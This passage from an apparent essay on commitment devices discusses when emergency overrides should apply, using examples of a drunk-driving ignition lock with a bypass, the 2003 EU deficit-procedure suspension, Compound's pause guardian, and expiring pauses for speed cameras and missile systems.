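An override can limit the damage when these designs fail, but something must determine when it applies. Rich considers whether a car that refuses to start for drunk drivers should have an emergency bypass. A man who has been drinking might be the only person able to drive his wife to the hospital to give birth. But such emergencies are rare, and drunk people are poor judges of them. Suppose the sensor blocks 10,000 drunk drivers. Ten have a real emergency and use the bypass, and 2% of the rest use it without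 one. That makes about 200 abuses, so only around 5% of the uses are genuine.

The bypass could alert the police automatically, which would deter some abuse but take up much of the police time that the sensor saves. Rich also points out that the husband might stay sober if he knew the car had no bypass. Schelling's point that loopholes weaken a commitment applies here too.

The people who control an override may have their own reasons to use it. When the EU's finance ministers suspended the deficit procedure against France and Germany in 2003, the two countries could vote on each other's cases. A suspension with no end date can amount to a new rule, because nobody enforces the old one.

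One partial remedy is to separate the power to stop a system from the power to change it. Compound, a lending program on Ethereum, has a "pause guardian" that can halt new loans but can't stop people from repaying their debts or withdrawing their deposits. Thieves who took over the guardian could disrupt the business but couldn't use the pause to trap depositors' money. However, the guardian can also halt liquidations, which protects borrowers if a price is faulty but leaves depositors with the losses if it is right.

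An override can also have an expiry date. If a pause ended after two weeks unless a court or legislature extended it, an operator could deal with an emergency but could not quietly abolish the rule. That would suit speed cameras, because the authorities can refund wrongful fines if the cameras restart too early. But a system that can launch missiles should stay off until someone with the authority to restart it does so.
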